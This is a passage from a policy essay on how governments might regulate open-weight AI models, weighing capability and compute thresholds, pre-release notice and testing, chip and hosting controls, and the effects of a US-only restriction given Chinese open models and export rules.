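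*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies the main weakness: nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and an open model that a badly drawn line lets through spreads around the world. Whether Kimi K3 counts as safe, for example, depends on the test. It would count as safe if the test were turning browser flaws into working attacks that run any code, because it failed all 41 tasks, but not if the test were whether a model had ever completed the simulated network attack, which it has done at least once.

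A compute threshold avoids this dispute because developers know roughly how much computing they will use. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and better training methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that open-weight models already exceed the capabilities that American regulators had tried to restrict. Lawmakers would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, which would gradually bring in more models that are harmless, or replace it with capability tests.

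### Notice and testing before release

The law could instead require developers to notify the government before they publish weights, as programmers did with encryption code. This would be a small burden and would still let developers decide whether to publish. But testing a model takes longer than reading an encryption program, so if notice came on the day of release, officials would mostly learn of dangers too late to prevent them.

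The release of Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much notice would be useful. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23. In that week, they found that the model trailed the best closed models and that its safeguards didn't prevent attacks. But they had not been able to run their full set of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyberattack ability on a single benchmark. About ten days is therefore enough to give defenders a useful warning, but hardly enough to judge with confidence that a model is safe.

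A notice requirement is weak because officials who discover a serious danger can only ask the developer to wait. Compulsory testing would let them stop the release, and the best reason for it is that nobody can recall the weights afterward.

Testing can also give false reassurance. AISI believes its results slightly understate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Attackers can spend as long as they like trying to do so. A regulator aware of this might refuse any model it was unsure about, which could come to include most models as they improved. A legal deadline for the decision would limit such caution, but some models would then be released before they were fully tested.

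### Controlling chips and hosting instead

The remaining option is to leave publication unrestricted and control the resources people need to use a model at scale. Khawam favors controls at these chokepoints, which can constrain large companies without requiring scientists to get permission to publish.

But such controls barely affect small groups. No data center would notice AISI's attempt at a network attack, which cost $1.19. Hosting companies could look for criminal use among their customers, but they would miss a gang with its own servers.

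Chip controls may also give China a reason to support open weights. According to the Jamestown Foundation, China supports open models partly to compensate for its shortage of computing power, because they give domestic chipmakers a model to optimize their products for. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter American controls strengthen China's incentives to acquire AI capabilities by deepening the dependence that drives those incentives. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, goes further and concludes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if Schiffer is right, controls might still limit how many people a dangerous model can serve, which is a more modest and realistic aim.

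### If only the United States restricted open models

In *Where the Weight Lies*, an article in the online national security law publication Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. They also raise its consequences for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. These questions are hardest to answer for a rule that binds only American developers.

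In late 2026 such a rule would do little to keep capable models from attackers, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Ergo, would still be available. The rule would burden American developers and everyone who prefers their models. Lambert thought Meta's new open model and one from the startup Reflection had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. A rule that delayed releases like these could widen the gap again.

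The June 2026 order against Anthropic offers a small preview, although it concerned hosted models. An article in Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive license and advertised access without borders. The article calls this the market's reply, but Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order, so the order only helped it market the model. Such marketing can still work. At a CNAS event, Saif Khan said he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models over American frontier models, at least on the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

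Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away, selling products around them and profiting from the dependence, and compares it to Huawei's in telecommunications. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. But customers do depend on the supplier, mainly for the next model, which matters a great deal in a field that moves this quickly.

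A US-only rule would also fail to address the danger that worries many American officials most. In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that an authoritarian government's military use of AI is just as dangerous whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Anthropic sells closed models, so this argument does not obviously serve its commercial interest. Restricting American publication would do nothing about a secret Chinese model. CNAS (2026) complains instead that Chinese models are spreading among American companies and displacing American open-source developers. Limiting the use of Chinese models in the United States might help with that, but limiting the release of American models would make it worse.

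All of this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. The draft export rules came in October, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats them as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), however, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so now.

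If Beijing did hold back its strongest models, an American restriction would deny attackers much more, because they would have no better model to download. Congress could allow for this by making any control depend on foreign availability. An agency would compare each new American model with the best open foreign model, and restrict the American one only if it was clearly more dangerous. On Raschka's index, Amazon could have released Ergo under such a rule, while the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 would have needed further review. The agency would have to compare dangerous abilities instead of general scores, and repeat the comparison every few months.
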